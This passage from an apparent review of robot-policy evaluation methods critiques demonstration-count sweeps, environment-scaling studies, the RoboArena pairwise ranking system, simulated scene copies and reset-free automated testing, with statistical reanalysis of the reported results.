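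The flat part of π0.5's curve could mean that more demonstrations stopped helping, or that the model had too little training to benefit from them. Published configurations for π0.5 run for 20,000 to 30,000 steps or more. Cowling chose 6,000 steps to save time, after a pilot run in which the training loss had stopped falling. The pilot used a different fine-tuning recipe, and he didn't recheck the length after switching recipes.

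The recordings show that with 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 fails mostly after reaching the ball. It got its gripper to the ball in 37 or 38 of 40 rollouts but carried the ball in only 28 to 31. A slipping gripper is an unlikely cause, because ACT succeeds about 90% of the time with the same gripper. Other possible causes are too little training and keeping part of the model fixed during fine-tuning.

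Researchers have three main ways to set the length of training in a sweep:

| Rule | What stays the same | What changes with more data | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | Amount of computation | Each frame appears less often | Too little training on large sets |
| Fixed passes | How often each frame appears | Steps and computation increase | Too few steps on small sets |
| Tuning at each size | How close training comes to its best result | Steps, passes and perhaps other settings | High cost, and tuning to the test |

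*Learning the Right Abstraction* trains for the same number of steps on each set of recordings, which keeps the amount of computation constant. It describes the number of different recordings as the only variable, but training on the smallest set also repeats each recording five times as often as training on the full set.

Training every model for the same number of passes over its demonstrations would remove this problem from Cowling's study, and he plans to retrain his policies this way. At 31 passes, training π0.5 on 200 demonstrations would take about 100,000 steps, or a week per model at the speed he reports. Using 1.9 passes for every model would take much less compute, but the 12-demonstration model would then train for only about 360 steps, and the learning rate in his recipe takes 1,000 steps to reach its full value.

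Chand and Villa Floran conclude that π0.5 needs two to five times fewer demonstrations than π0, based on one training run per model and data size. At every small data size they used six to eight passes over the data, which may have put a model that learns slowly at a disadvantage. On the Spatial suite, π0 succeeded in 63% of rollouts with 50 demonstrations, after fewer than 1,000 training steps, judging by the lengths of the full-data runs. With all 432 demonstrations, π0 needed about 2,000 steps to reach 70%, while π0.5 needed about 200. Some of π0's apparent need for more demonstrations may therefore be a need for more steps. Chand and Villa Floran also report each run's best checkpoint, which makes the scores somewhat too high, for the reasons given in the section on Atari 100k.

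Tuning the training length for each dataset size is closest to what a careful user would do. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) partly does this, using 800 passes over the smallest set and 75 over the largest so that all policies can converge. The number of training steps still rises almost tenfold, from 53,000 to 500,000.

Testing many checkpoints on the robot is slow, so researchers can instead decide when to stop training by measuring error on demonstrations kept out of training. Cowling's follow-up, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, shows that the choice of error matters. The standard loss for Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA measures how well the network repairs a corrupted sequence of actions. In every run, this loss on unseen demonstrations was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, and then rose,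 even though the actions the policies produced stayed as close to the demonstrator's or came closer.

The action error of ACT and SmolVLA stopped falling before the end of training at every data size, while Diffusion Policy's was still falling at the end with 100 and 200 demonstrations. Cowling saved only two checkpoints per run for π0.5, too few to plot this curve, so its plateau remains unexplained. He also hasn't tested intermediate checkpoints on the robot, so success might keep rising after the action error levels off.

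A check that takes less compute is to train longer on only the largest set. *DataMIL* (2025), which studies how to select training data for robots, retrained the policy that used all its data with two and four times as many steps. The extra training gave no consistent benefit, so under-training did not explain that policy's low scores. For π0.5 with 200 demonstrations, each model would take about 21 hours to train with twice the steps and 42 hours with four times the steps. If success stayed near 70%, under-training would be unlikely to explain the plateau.

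### Which weights to train

π0.5 consists of a vision-language model, which processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network called the action expert, which produces the movements. Cowling first fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This recipe trained 0.07% of the model's weights and succeeded in 4 of 110 rollouts. He then kept the vision-language model frozen and trained the whole action expert, 17% of the weights. That recipe succeeded in 130 of 200 rollouts with the same data, steps and learning rate.

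The 61-point gap is larger than the effect of going from 12 to 200 demonstrations for any policy except ACT. A researcher who had only the LoRA results could easily have concluded that π0.5 doesn't work on this arm and that more demonstrations don't help.

Using the same learning rate for both recipes probably put LoRA at a disadvantage. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* finds that in language models, the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. When Cowling raised the learning rate tenfold for one LoRA model, it succeeded in 5 of 10 rollouts instead of none. *LoRA Without Regret* also finds that LoRA does worse when the added matrices are only in the attention layers, where Cowling had put almost all of his.

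On an industrial arm, the result was almost the opposite. Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie (2026), in *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, for four assembly tasks. Task completion was 15% when they trained only the action expert, 74% with the best LoRA recipe and 76% when they trained all the weights. But their LoRA recipe also trained the whole vision encoder, the part that processes images, so it changed about 180 times as many weights as Cowling's. When they froze the encoder, task completion fell to 14%. Readers therefore learn little about a recipe from the name "LoRA" unless the paper lists which weights it trains.

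These results also suggest that freezing the vision-language model may have contributed to π0.5's plateau. When Chand and Villa Floran froze it, π0.5's best success rate with all the demonstrations fell by 23 points on the Spatial suite and by 51 on Long. But success on Spatial still rose from 29% with 25 demonstrations to 64% with 100, so freezing reduced success there without causing a plateau. The comparison with Cowling's arm is loose, since 100 demonstrations for ten tasks are only about ten per task.

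### Arms that never start

In 282 of Cowling's 1,340 rollouts, the arm never started the task. Cowling typically did not move the arm for the first 2.8 seconds of a demonstration, and some policies apparently learned to stay in the starting position. Diffusion Policy failed to start in 106 of 110 rollouts. After Cowling cut the idle opening from the same demonstrations and retrained the policy, it failed to start in only 15 of 150 rollouts, and its successes rose from 3 of 110 to 49 of 150.

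Cutting the opening probably caused most of this improvement. Cowling ran the two sets of tests on different days, but when he retrained a model on the untrimmed demonstrations and tested it alongside the models trained on trimmed ones, it still failed to start in 9 of 10 rollouts. Light also has some effect. Five copies of Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed demonstrations started in 16 of 50 rollouts in bright light and 2 of 50 in dim light.

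The length of the predicted sequence may explain why some policies froze. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, so for the first frames of a typical demonstration, the correct prediction is to stay still throughout. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds, which usually includes the first movement, and it always started moving. But π0.5 predicts only about 1.7 seconds and never froze, so sequence length can't be the whole explanation.

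*Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) found that policies can also get stuck partway through more dexterous tasks. Their predicted actions varied less while they were stuck, which suggests that they kept repeating the same ineffective movement rather than switching between alternatives.

Failures to start changed the shape of SmolVLA's curve. Its success rate peaks at 53% with 50 demonstrations, then falls to 35% and 38% with the two larger datasets. Among rollouts in which the arm moved, the success rates from 12 to 200 demonstrations are 11%, 33%, 66%, 61% and 71%, so more data did not obviously make it worse at handling the ball. However, these rollouts are not a random sample. With 200 demonstrations, one copy of the model accounts for 10 of the 21 rollouts that started, so the 71% mostly describes the copies that start reliably.

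Action error on held-out demonstrations can't reveal whether a policy will fail to start the arm, because the demonstrator always moves in the end. In Cowling's follow-up, the untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest action error on unseen demonstrations, although it had succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. Its error was lower partly because it covered only the next 24 actions, compared with 100 for ACT. But SmolVLA and π0.5 were both scored over 50 actions, and their errors with 200 demonstrations were almost equal even though their success rates were 38% and 73%. Recording separately whether the arm started takes no extra rollouts and would have exposed the problem on the first day of testing.

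### How new the test positions were

More demonstrations also meant that the test positions were closer to positions in the training set. With 12 demonstrations, the green ball was typically 25 mm from the nearest training position. With 200, it was typically 5 mm away and never more than 11 mm, which is less than half the ball's 29 mm width. The rising curves therefore reflect both more practice at picking up a ball and less need to adjust to new positions.

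Cowling found that arrangements farther from the 12-demonstration set tended to have lower success rates. The correlation was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), and the ten arrangements tested are too few to separate the effect of distance from other difficulties, such as a ball partly outside the camera's view.

A sweep could separate the two effects by keeping one part of the table free of balls in every training set and also testing the policy there. The distance from those test positions to the nearest training position would then depend much less on the number of demonstrations, and the curve would show whether more demonstrations help the policy in places where it was not trained.

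## Counting training environments instead of demonstrations

All the demonstrations in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* came from one table. Varying the number of demonstrations from one place measures how quickly a policy learns a task there, but it is weak evidence of how the policy will perform elsewhere. If every recording comes from one room, the lighting, table and clutter hardly vary, so the policy can't learn which of them to ignore.

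Researchers have to vary the number of environments a policy learns from to find out how it will do in new ones. An environment here is a place, such as a kitchen or an office desk, with its furniture, lighting and clutter.

### Thirty-two places

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with a portable hand-held gripper. They trained a separate Diffusion Policy on each dataset and ran more than 15,000 rollouts on a real arm. They studied two tasks in depth. In Pour Water, the robot grasps a bottle, tips it over a mug and sets it down on a red coaster. The bottle stays capped during tests. In Mouse Arrangement, the robot puts a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward.

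For each task they ran three sweeps: 32 objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and 32 places with a different object in each. They recorded 120 demonstrations per object, place or pair, of which about 90% were usable. They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects, places or pairs, using between one in 32 and all of the demonstrations for each. They left out the smallest datasets, which gave 21 policies per sweep.

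They tested each policy from the two sweeps over places with five rollouts in each of eight unseen places. At every starting position, all 21 policies ran in random order, and the testers did not know which one was running. The testers scored each step of the task out of three points, and the scores below are shares of the maximum. Each score comes from 40 rollouts of one policy trained on all the demonstrations from the given number of places.

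| Task and sweep | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour Water, same object | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.96 | −0.84 |
| Mouse Arrangement, same object | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.87 | −0.47 |
| Pour Water, new objects | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.88 | −0.58 |
| Mouse Arrangement, new objects | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.92 | −0.68 |

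With about a hundred demonstrations from a single place, the policies almost always failed elsewhere. The last column comes from fitting a power law to the six scores in each row:

1 − score = β × X^α

Here X is the number of places and α is the exponent. Under a power law, each doubling of X reduces the distance from a perfect score by the same percentage, which is 44% when α is −0.84 and 28% when α is −0.47.

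### The same number of demonstrations from more places

In the table, the number of demonstrations rises with the number of places, but the other policies in the grid separate the two. Policies trained on about 850 demonstrations from eight places, with the same object throughout, scored 0.69 on Pour Water and 0.60 on Mouse Arrangement. Those trained on about the same number from 32 places scored 0.96 and 0.78.

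Quadrupling the demonstrations from each of the 32 places raised the Mouse Arrangement score from 0.78 to 0.87 but left Pour Water at 0.96. Extra demonstrations can therefore help, but they soon stop helping. In a separate experiment with 16 places and four objects in each, the Pour Water score rose from 0.48 with 64 demonstrations to 0.78 with 400, then stayed between 0.73 and 0.80 up to 6,400. Extra objects in the same place also added little. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reports that the score with 16 places was 0.74 with one object in each and 0.73 with four.

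Lin and colleagues recommend collecting about 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each. They tested this approach on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people recorded the data in one afternoon. In the eight test places, the policies succeeded in 87.5% of rollouts for the towel and 90% for the charger.

### Extrapolating from six points

The evidence that more places help is strong, since the values in all four rows of the table rise almost without exception. The shape of the curve is much less certain. Lin and colleagues use their power law to predict that Mouse Arrangement would need 1,191 pairs of places and objects to reach a score of 0.99 with new objects. If the six points deviate from the line independently and normally, the 95% interval for that number runs from about 190 to 240,000.

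This interval also depends on a power law being the right curve. An exponential curve, in which every added pair reduces the remaining distance by the same percentage, fits the six Mouse Arrangement scores better and predicts that 57 pairs would be enough. The exponential curve fits better in two of the table's four rows and worse in two, so we can't tell from these data which curve is right.

The highest scores strongly affect the exponent because the fit uses the logarithm of their distance from a perfect score, which is very small. With 32 places and the same object, the Pour Water policy lost 16 of a possible 360 points. If one perfect rollout had failed completely, the loss would have been 25 points and the exponent about −0.75 instead of −0.84.

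The sweeps also rest on one selection of places, because each larger set contained all the smaller ones. In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in a sweep over objects by drawing up to five random sets for each number of objects. An exponential curve fitted better than a power law on both of their tasks. They argue that a power law would imply unlimited growth, but a power law for the distance from a perfect score also levels off, so the two curves differ only in how fast they level off. They also trained 20 policies on different random sets of eight objects, and performance varied considerably. Lin and colleagues might likewise have found a different exponent with another choice of 32 places.

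### Eight test places

The paper summarises its results as a 90% success rate in "any new environment". Averaged over the four tasks, the success rate was 80% to 95% in seven of the eight test places and 70% in the other, where the robot poured correctly in two of five rollouts.

The overall average is 89%. If the 160 rollouts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 84% to 94%. Treating the eight places as a sample of all places widens it to about 81% to 96%. Testing a fifth task in the same eight places would not enlarge that sample.

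The test environments also weren't entirely new. The same red coaster appeared in every Pour Water environment, always about 10 centimetres to the right of the mug. A policy could have learned to use it as a landmark, and it would not be there in a stranger's kitchen.

### From 3 to 104 locations

The robotics company Physical Intelligence ran a similar sweep with a much larger model and longer tasks in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025). Two-armed robots on wheels had to put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and make a bed. The full model learned from about 400 hours of recordings of such robots in about 100 homes. It also learned from data from other robots, written descriptions of household tasks and images from the web. These other sources made up 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training.

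The team pretrained a model on recordings of other robots and then trained it further on recordings of the wheeled robots from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. All six models saw the same number of different training examples, so more locations did not mean more data. The team tested the models in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were absent from training, normally with ten rollouts per task, or 40 per model, in four rooms. They scored the steps of each task and alternated between models in case conditions changed. Average performance generally improved with the number of locations.

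The amount of data stayed the same, but each new home brought new furniture and household objects as well as a new room, so the sweep can't show which of these mattered.

The 104 homes also don't include the many others where stationary robot arms were recorded. Every model had learned from those recordings before the sweep began, so even the model with 3 locations had been trained on data from far more than three homes. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.5* (2025), reports how often the full model succeeded at putting away objects that the user named. Without the stationary-arm recordings, success fell from 83% to 57% for familiar kinds of objects and from 94% to 31% for unfamiliar ones. A laboratory with recordings from 104 homes and no other data should therefore not expect the same curve.

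### A control that has seen the test homes

Black and colleagues also trained a control model on data that included the test homes. The model trained on 104 locations performed about as well as this control.

Suppose a policy scores 0.80 in new homes. The missing 0.20 could be due to the homes being new, or to drawers that are hard for the robot to open anywhere. If a control policy trained in those same homes scores 0.82, training there adds only about 0.02, and recording more homes would probably help little. If the control scores 0.95, most of the shortfall comes from the homes being new. Lin and colleagues had no such control for their test places, so we can't tell how many of their policies' remaining failures came from unfamiliar surroundings.

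A control is only informative if it is a strong model. The team trained another control on data from the test homes but without the data from other robots, the web images and the descriptions, and it performed significantly worse. If this had been the only control, the model trained on 104 locations would have seemed to do better in unseen homes than a model trained on data from those homes.

The match with the stronger control is also imprecise. If we assume that single-rollout scores have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the 95% interval for the difference between two models with 40 rollouts each is about ±13 points. Seeing the home during training could therefore raise scores by ten points, and the test might well not detect it.

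The number of homes is a tighter limit on any claim about new homes in general. The team tested the full model in three real homes, with ten rollouts for each task in each home, and it did about as well there as in the mock rooms. If the spread between environments is 0.25, as assumed in the first section, three homes give a standard error of 0.14. The comparison with the control is more robust because both models worked in the same rooms.

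A home that was absent from training can still contain familiar plates and drawer handles. To test the robot with unfamiliar objects, the team asked it to put things like a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles in a drawer, all kinds of object absent from the robot training data. As the number of training locations grew, performance improved more slowly with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones. The full model still did better with the unfamiliar objects, at 94% against 83%, perhaps partly because the average for familiar objects also included a second task, putting things in a sink. To measure the effect of familiar furniture, researchers could test in homes where every cabinet has a type of handle that is not in the training data.

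### Replications and counter-evidence

The most direct support since then comes from simulation. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) trained policies to stack cups, keeping the total at 1,000 demonstrations while varying the number of simulated worlds they came from between 10 and 1,000. Success in 100 unseen scenes rose steadily with the number of worlds. A hundred scenes is a far better sample than eight places or three homes. However, the training worlds differ only in objects, layouts and backgrounds within one simulator, so the test is closer to Procgen's new levels than to an unfamiliar real kitchen.

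*MolmoB0T* (2026) found the opposite in a larger experiment. Its policies learned from 50,000 simulated demonstrations of picking up objects, and increasing the number of simulated environments had little effect on their performance in unseen simulated houses or on a real robot. The paper suggests that a strong pretrained vision model may have made visual variety less important. It also notes that each environment has several rooms, and that seeing the trend may require a test with fewer environments. The real-robot result is weak evidence about new places because all 30 rollouts for each policy took place in one room.

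In the same study, performance improved as the number of demonstrations rose from 10,000 to 50,000 with 5,000 environments. That is an increase from 2 to 10 demonstrations per environment, well below the 50 that Lin and colleagues recommend. The two studies are compatible if a policy benefits most from whatever its training data lack.

The most useful kind of variety also depends on the test. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared training on one object in eight scenes with training on eight objects in one scene each. Training on more scenes was better by 6.6 percentage points in unseen scenes, and training on more objects was better by 9.4 points with unseen objects.

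The exponents also differ widely between studies. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), increasing the number of static environments from 100 to 10,000 raised the success rate under new camera perspectives from 0.27 to 0.43. A power law through the two corresponding failure rates has an exponent of only about −0.05. *Physical AI* concludes that controlled scaling studies are still rare and have not established universal exponents.

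Several newer real-robot studies use even fewer test environments than the originals. *RoboPocket* (2026) collected data in 32 environments to check the power law with its own recording system, but tested in only three scenes. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) compares 3, 5 and 10 training environments on six tasks, with four unseen test environments. It reports results from the best checkpoint for each number of training environments, which would inflate the scores if that checkpoint was chosen using the test rollouts.

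Performance in unseen environments depends heavily on the model and the task. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) tested robots in new environments with unseen objects, on tasks they had been trained on. Vision-language-action models without earlier robot training almost never succeeded, and pretrained ones had modest success. DreamZero, which predicts a video of what will happen along with its actions, did better. The paper attributes this to the video prediction, so adding training environments is not the only way to improve generalisation.

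In *MolmoB0T*, a policy trained entirely in simulation succeeded at picking up and placing objects in 79.2% of 120 rollouts across four real environments. A version of π0.5 adapted to the same type of arm succeeded in 39.2%. The 40-point gap is too large to be rollout noise, though four environments is still a small sample. A specialist policy from the same project did much worse at opening doors, succeeding in two of nine attempts on three real doors, partly because of hardware faults.

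## RoboArena: comparing robot policies across many laboratories

The real-robot tests in the last section covered at most eight new places, because each team had to find and prepare its own. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads this work over seven universities. Evaluators choose their own scenes and tasks instead of using a held-out list, and compare two policies at a time.

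All seven universities have the same kind of robot, DROID, which is a single arm with a gripper and a wrist camera. It stands on a table that evaluators can wheel to a new spot. Using a large public dataset of recordings from DROID robots, developers can train policies that work in new scenes without fine-tuning.

### One comparison

The evaluator requests two policies from a central server, which picks them at random. The policies run on remote computers, and the evaluator sees only their network addresses. As in the Toyota Research Institute's trials, the evaluator therefore doesn't know which policy is running. This matters because at least one evaluator had helped develop some of the policies.

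The evaluator arranges the objects, writes an instruction, and runs the two policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions. They give each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, say which they preferred, and explain why. They can change any part of the setup before the next comparison. Each comparison earns the evaluator a credit towards having their own policy tested.

The preference can reflect differences that the progress score misses. In one comparison, both policies closed a drawer most of the way, but one turned to plastic food before returning to the drawer. In 11% of comparisons, the preference did not match the progress scores.

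### From preferences to a ranking

The standard way to turn preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy a strength θ and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

Suppose evaluators prefer A to B in 30 of 40 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's estimated lead over B is ln 3, or about 1.10. If they also prefer B to C in 30 of 40, B's lead over C is also 1.10, and A's lead over C is 2.20. The model then predicts that evaluators will prefer A to C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even if they never compared the two directly.

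This prediction can fail when policies have different strengths. Suppose evaluators do compare A and C 40 times and prefer A only 24 times. The best fit to all 120 comparisons predicts that evaluators prefer A to B 62% of the time and A to C 73% of the time, but the actual shares are 75% and 60%. The model still ranks A first and C last, but its predictions are wrong for every pair.

Atreya and colleagues therefore propose a version that sorts comparisons into hidden groups of tasks:

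P(A preferred to B) = Σ ν_t × q_A,t × (1 − q_B,t)

Here ν_t is the share of comparisons in group t, and q_A,t is the probability that A solves a task from that group. This probability depends on A's overall strength, the group's difficulty and any particular skill A has at such tasks. If A solves 70% of the tasks in a group and B solves 50%, A alone succeeds in 35% of comparisons and B alone in 15%. If they solve 2% and 1%, only one of them succeeds in about 3% of comparisons, so very hard tasks provide little evidence about which policy is better.

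The algorithm infers the groups from the preferences alone. With seven policies and the default of 60 groups, it fits over 500 parameters to 612 comparisons and penalises large values to limit overfitting. The formula also leaves out cases in which both policies succeed or both fail. The paper adds a term for ties, but the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie still add up to less than 1, so the model's outputs are not true probabilities, though it may still rank policies well.

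### Agreement with an exhaustive test

The team tested the method on seven policies. Two build on π0 and five on PaliGemma, a vision-language model, and many of the differences between them are in how they encode movements. After each of the 612 comparisons, evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task, which gave 4,284 rollouts in total. The team ranked the policies by their average progress across these rollouts and called this the "oracle" ranking. The team also compared the oracle with a conventional evaluation of 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy.

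Rankings from pairwise comparisons correlated better with the oracle than the conventional evaluation did, and the version with task groups had the highest correlation. The correlation was high after about 100 comparisons (200 rollouts, against 308 in the conventional evaluation) and rose further with more comparisons. Averaging the progress scores from the comparisons also worked well.

This test favours RoboArena because the oracle uses RoboArena's tasks and includes the rollouts from the comparisons. The conventional evaluation could measure its 17 tasks perfectly and still disagree with the oracle because the tasks differ. A fairer test would compute both rankings from some universities' data and check them against an oracle built from the other universities' data.

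A high correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) lists the seven policies' average progress. Six are between 35% and 46%, and the seventh, which encodes movements in coarse steps, is at 5%. If a test reversed the top six policies' scores, giving the best policy the lowest of the six scores and so on, its correlation with the true scores would still be 0.89.

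Badithela and colleagues scored the same policies in a video model, which predicts what the cameras would show as the robot moves. The scores correlated highly with real results across all seven policies, but the correlation fell to only 0.05 when the weakest policy was excluded.

### Which policies the data can separate

Abuelsamen and *PhAIL* both criticise RoboArena for not reporting confidence intervals, and Abuelsamen also criticises it for not reporting the number of trials per policy. The number of trials behind the oracle is easy to work out, since each policy ran once in each of its 612 comparisons. The missing intervals are a more serious problem because so many of the policies have similar scores.

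Badithela and colleagues reanalysed a larger set of RoboArena data in October 2026, using sequential tests that limit the chance of any error in the ranking to 10%. After 5,106 rollouts, the tests could not separate the top five of the original seven policies. With all the available data, they placed π0-FAST above PG-Diff, but could not separate the three policies ranked between those two from each other or from either of the two.

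The Bradley–Terry model ranked every policy at each stage, but the order of the four policies below π0-FAST changed between 2,450 and 5,106 rollouts. A hundred comparisons are therefore enough to identify a very weak policy, but not the best of several similar ones.

The reanalysis also supplies the missing numbers for 15 policies. The table shows eight of them.

| Policy | Strength | Average progress | Comparisons |
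|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 1.23 ± 0.31 | 60.6% | 58 |
| π0.5 | 0.64 ± 0.14 | 47.6% | 564 |
| π0-FAST | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 45.5% | 739 |
| FB-195k | 0.43 ± 0.74 | 47.9% | 8 |
| PG-FSQ | 0.28 ± 0.13 | 41.8% | 762 |
| PG-Diff | 0.26 ± 0.13 | 40.4% | 751 |
| π0 | −0.14 ± 0.13 | 35.1% | 1,009 |
| PG-Bin | −3.53 ± 0.23 | 4.7% | 629 |

FB-195k ranks fourth of the 15 after only eight comparisons, but its rank is so uncertain that it could belong almost anywhere above last place. Some policies with too few evaluations no longer appear on the public leaderboard.

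The gap of 0.22 between π0-FAST and PG-FSQ means evaluators prefer π0-FAST about 55.5% of the time, ignoring ties. Detecting a preference this small with 80% power takes roughly 650 direct comparisons. The original 612 comparisons covered 21 pairs of policies, or about 29 per pair, although the model also uses indirect evidence.

RoboArena could need fewer rollouts if it stopped choosing pairs of policies at random. *AnyRank* runs more trials of policies whose order is still unclear. Once a pair is settled, it also reallocates that pair's share of the permitted error rate to the other pairs. It needed up to 50% fewer rollouts than a sequential test with the Bonferroni correction. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a newer real-robot benchmark, can also prioritise uncertain pairs.

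Badithela and colleagues also argue that the Bradley–Terry model can rank policies in the wrong order even with unlimited data. In their example, one policy always completes 80% or 90% of a task, while another completes all of it 70% of the time and otherwise nothing. If evaluators prefer whichever policy made more progress, the all-or-nothing policy wins 70% of comparisons, although its average progress is lower (70% against 85%). But the steadier policy never finishes the task, so someone who needs finished tasks would also prefer the all-or-nothing policy. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both comparison results and average progress.

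### What free choice of tasks costs

RoboArena's evaluators invent tasks as they go, so developers can't choose favourable tasks or tune a policy to a known list. The 612 comparisons covered dozens of scenes and hundreds of instructions, far more than a typical held-out set. But the comparisons came from only seven universities, and scenes in one laboratory may resemble each other even when the lighting, tablecloth and objects change.

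The ranking doesn't show how often a policy succeeds. A policy's average progress gives some indication, but it depends on which tasks the evaluators chose. If they choose harder tasks as policies improve, an unchanged policy's average will fall.

The mix of tasks can also change the ranking. According to a language model's summary of the evaluators' feedback, π0-FAST beat or tied its opponents more often than it lost in pick-and-place tasks, but did worse than them at wiping, erasing and opening drawers. The win rates support most of the summary's comparisons. Evaluators who chose more drawer tasks would therefore have ranked π0-FAST lower.

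The protocol also does not guarantee that a test scene is absent from a policy's training data. The universities have DROID robots, and some may have contributed recordings to the training dataset. Later policies could also train on test scenes, because the website shows past evaluations and the camera images go to a server that the policy's developer may run. Rearranging the scene for each comparison limits this problem, but familiar rooms and objects can reappear. RoboArena therefore provides good evidence about which policy works better across varied scenes, but weaker evidence that a policy works in places absent from its training data.

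Free choice also makes it hard to find out why a policy fails, because many things change between comparisons. Researchers need controlled tests to find the cause, and they can choose the test conditions efficiently. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) varied the object's position, the table's height and the camera viewpoint in three tasks. After each trial, a statistical model predicted the scores for all untested combinations, and the researchers next tested the combination expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most.

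They checked this against 2,331 real trials covering the possible combinations. With a budget of 100 trials, choosing conditions this way typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with choosing at random. The method estimates one policy's performance and does not compare policies. It also needs a list of conditions in advance, so it can't reveal problems caused by conditions that aren't on the list.

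### Rebuilding real scenes in simulation

Researchers can also test policies in more scenes by copying real ones into a simulator. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a two-to-five-minute video of a real scene. Software turns the video into a large collection of small coloured disks that together look like the scene from any angle, and derives solid surfaces for the physics simulation. Another program creates 3D objects from photographs. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and is ready within about an hour.

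The team built simulated copies of six real scenes and tested four policies, running each policy 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in its simulated copy. The average correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.90, and the lowest in any scene was 0.81. Scores on the ordinary LIBERO benchmark correlated poorly with real results. Nearly all the policies succeeded in 90% to 95% of LIBERO rollouts, but their real performance ranged from poor to good.

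With four policies, however, two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would reach a correlation of 0.81 about one time in ten. High correlations in all six scenes are more convincing, although the same policies appear in each. The simulated scores also correlated at 0.98 with RoboArena's progress scores, but the policies again included PG-Bin. Testing more policies of similar strength would show whether the simulator can distinguish between good ones.

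Jain and colleagues had to train each policy a little further, on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, before the simulated scores were reliable enough to rank policies. The simulator therefore tests a slightly altered policy, and the method doesn't work for a policy whose weights are unavailable. The six scenes contain only rigid objects, and simulating cloth or complicated contact remains difficult. Jain and colleagues recommend the simulator for quick checks during development, not as a replacement for real tests.

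### Robots that test without resets

*ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the human work in evaluations on a real robot. A vision-language model looks at the scene and writes a feasible task with a checklist. The robot attempts the task, and another model grades the video. The next task starts from wherever the objects ended up. One station completes 23 rollouts an hour, compared with 14.8 when people reset the scene. Running 100 rollouts takes five minutes of human attention instead of four hours.

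The policies get different tasks, so the system pairs rollouts from different policies when their tasks, objects and difficulty are similar. It then divides one win between the two policies in proportion to their progress. If one completes 60% of its task and the other 20%, they get 0.75 and 0.25 of a win. A Bradley–Terry model turns these shares into a ranking.

The ranking scores, based on 350 rollouts for each of five policies, had a correlation of 0.94 with average progress in a separate manual test of up to 40 rollouts per policy. Only the bottom two policies swapped places. DreamZero came first and π0.5 second, as in the RoboArena data.

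Success rates differed much more. DreamZero succeeded in 13.1% of rollouts without resets and 31.6% in the manual test. The policy that did worst without resets succeeded in 0.6% of those rollouts and 12.5% in the manual test. The two tests used different tasks, so none of these figures is a general success rate. In a follow-up experiment, π0.5 did better than NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 in all five placement tasks but worse in at least four of five rotation tasks, so the ranking depends on the mix of tasks here too.

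The automatic grader agreed with people on 90.7% of checklist questions, but about a third of the steps it marked as complete were not. This makes the progress scores too high, although correcting the grades by hand left the ranking unchanged. The lack of resets between tasks can also affect the comparison, because a policy that knocks objects into a corner makes its own later tasks harder. This may be a realistic test for a household robot, but it is harder to tell whether a policy failed because of the task or its earlier mistakes.

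Automation increases the number of rollouts but not the number of scenes. The main experiment used only four scenes, a small sample for a claim about new places. Sandhu and colleagues suggest using their system to compare unfinished policies in one laboratory, then sending the best to RoboArena for testing in many more scenes.

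## NitroGen and Game-TARS: testing game agents on games left out of training

In this section, an environment is a whole game. Raparthy and colleagues could list the 12 Procgen games they trained on and the four they held out. Newer game agents learn from thousands of hours of recordings of commercial games, and many start from a vision-language model that has already learned from game guides, forum posts and footage. This makes it hard to show that a test game is new to the agent.

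Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that neither success on held-out levels nor the reuse of one learning algorithm across many games shows that a trained policy transfers to a new game.

### Removing a game from 40,000 hours of video

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, January 2026) presents an agent trained on 40,000 hours of public videos of more than 1,000 games. Each video includes a picture of the player's gamepad, on which the pressed buttons light up. A program reads the buttons from this picture with 96% accuracy per frame, and the team then hides the picture so that the agent can't read the actions from it. NitroGen predicts the next 16 actions from one frame and can't read instructions.

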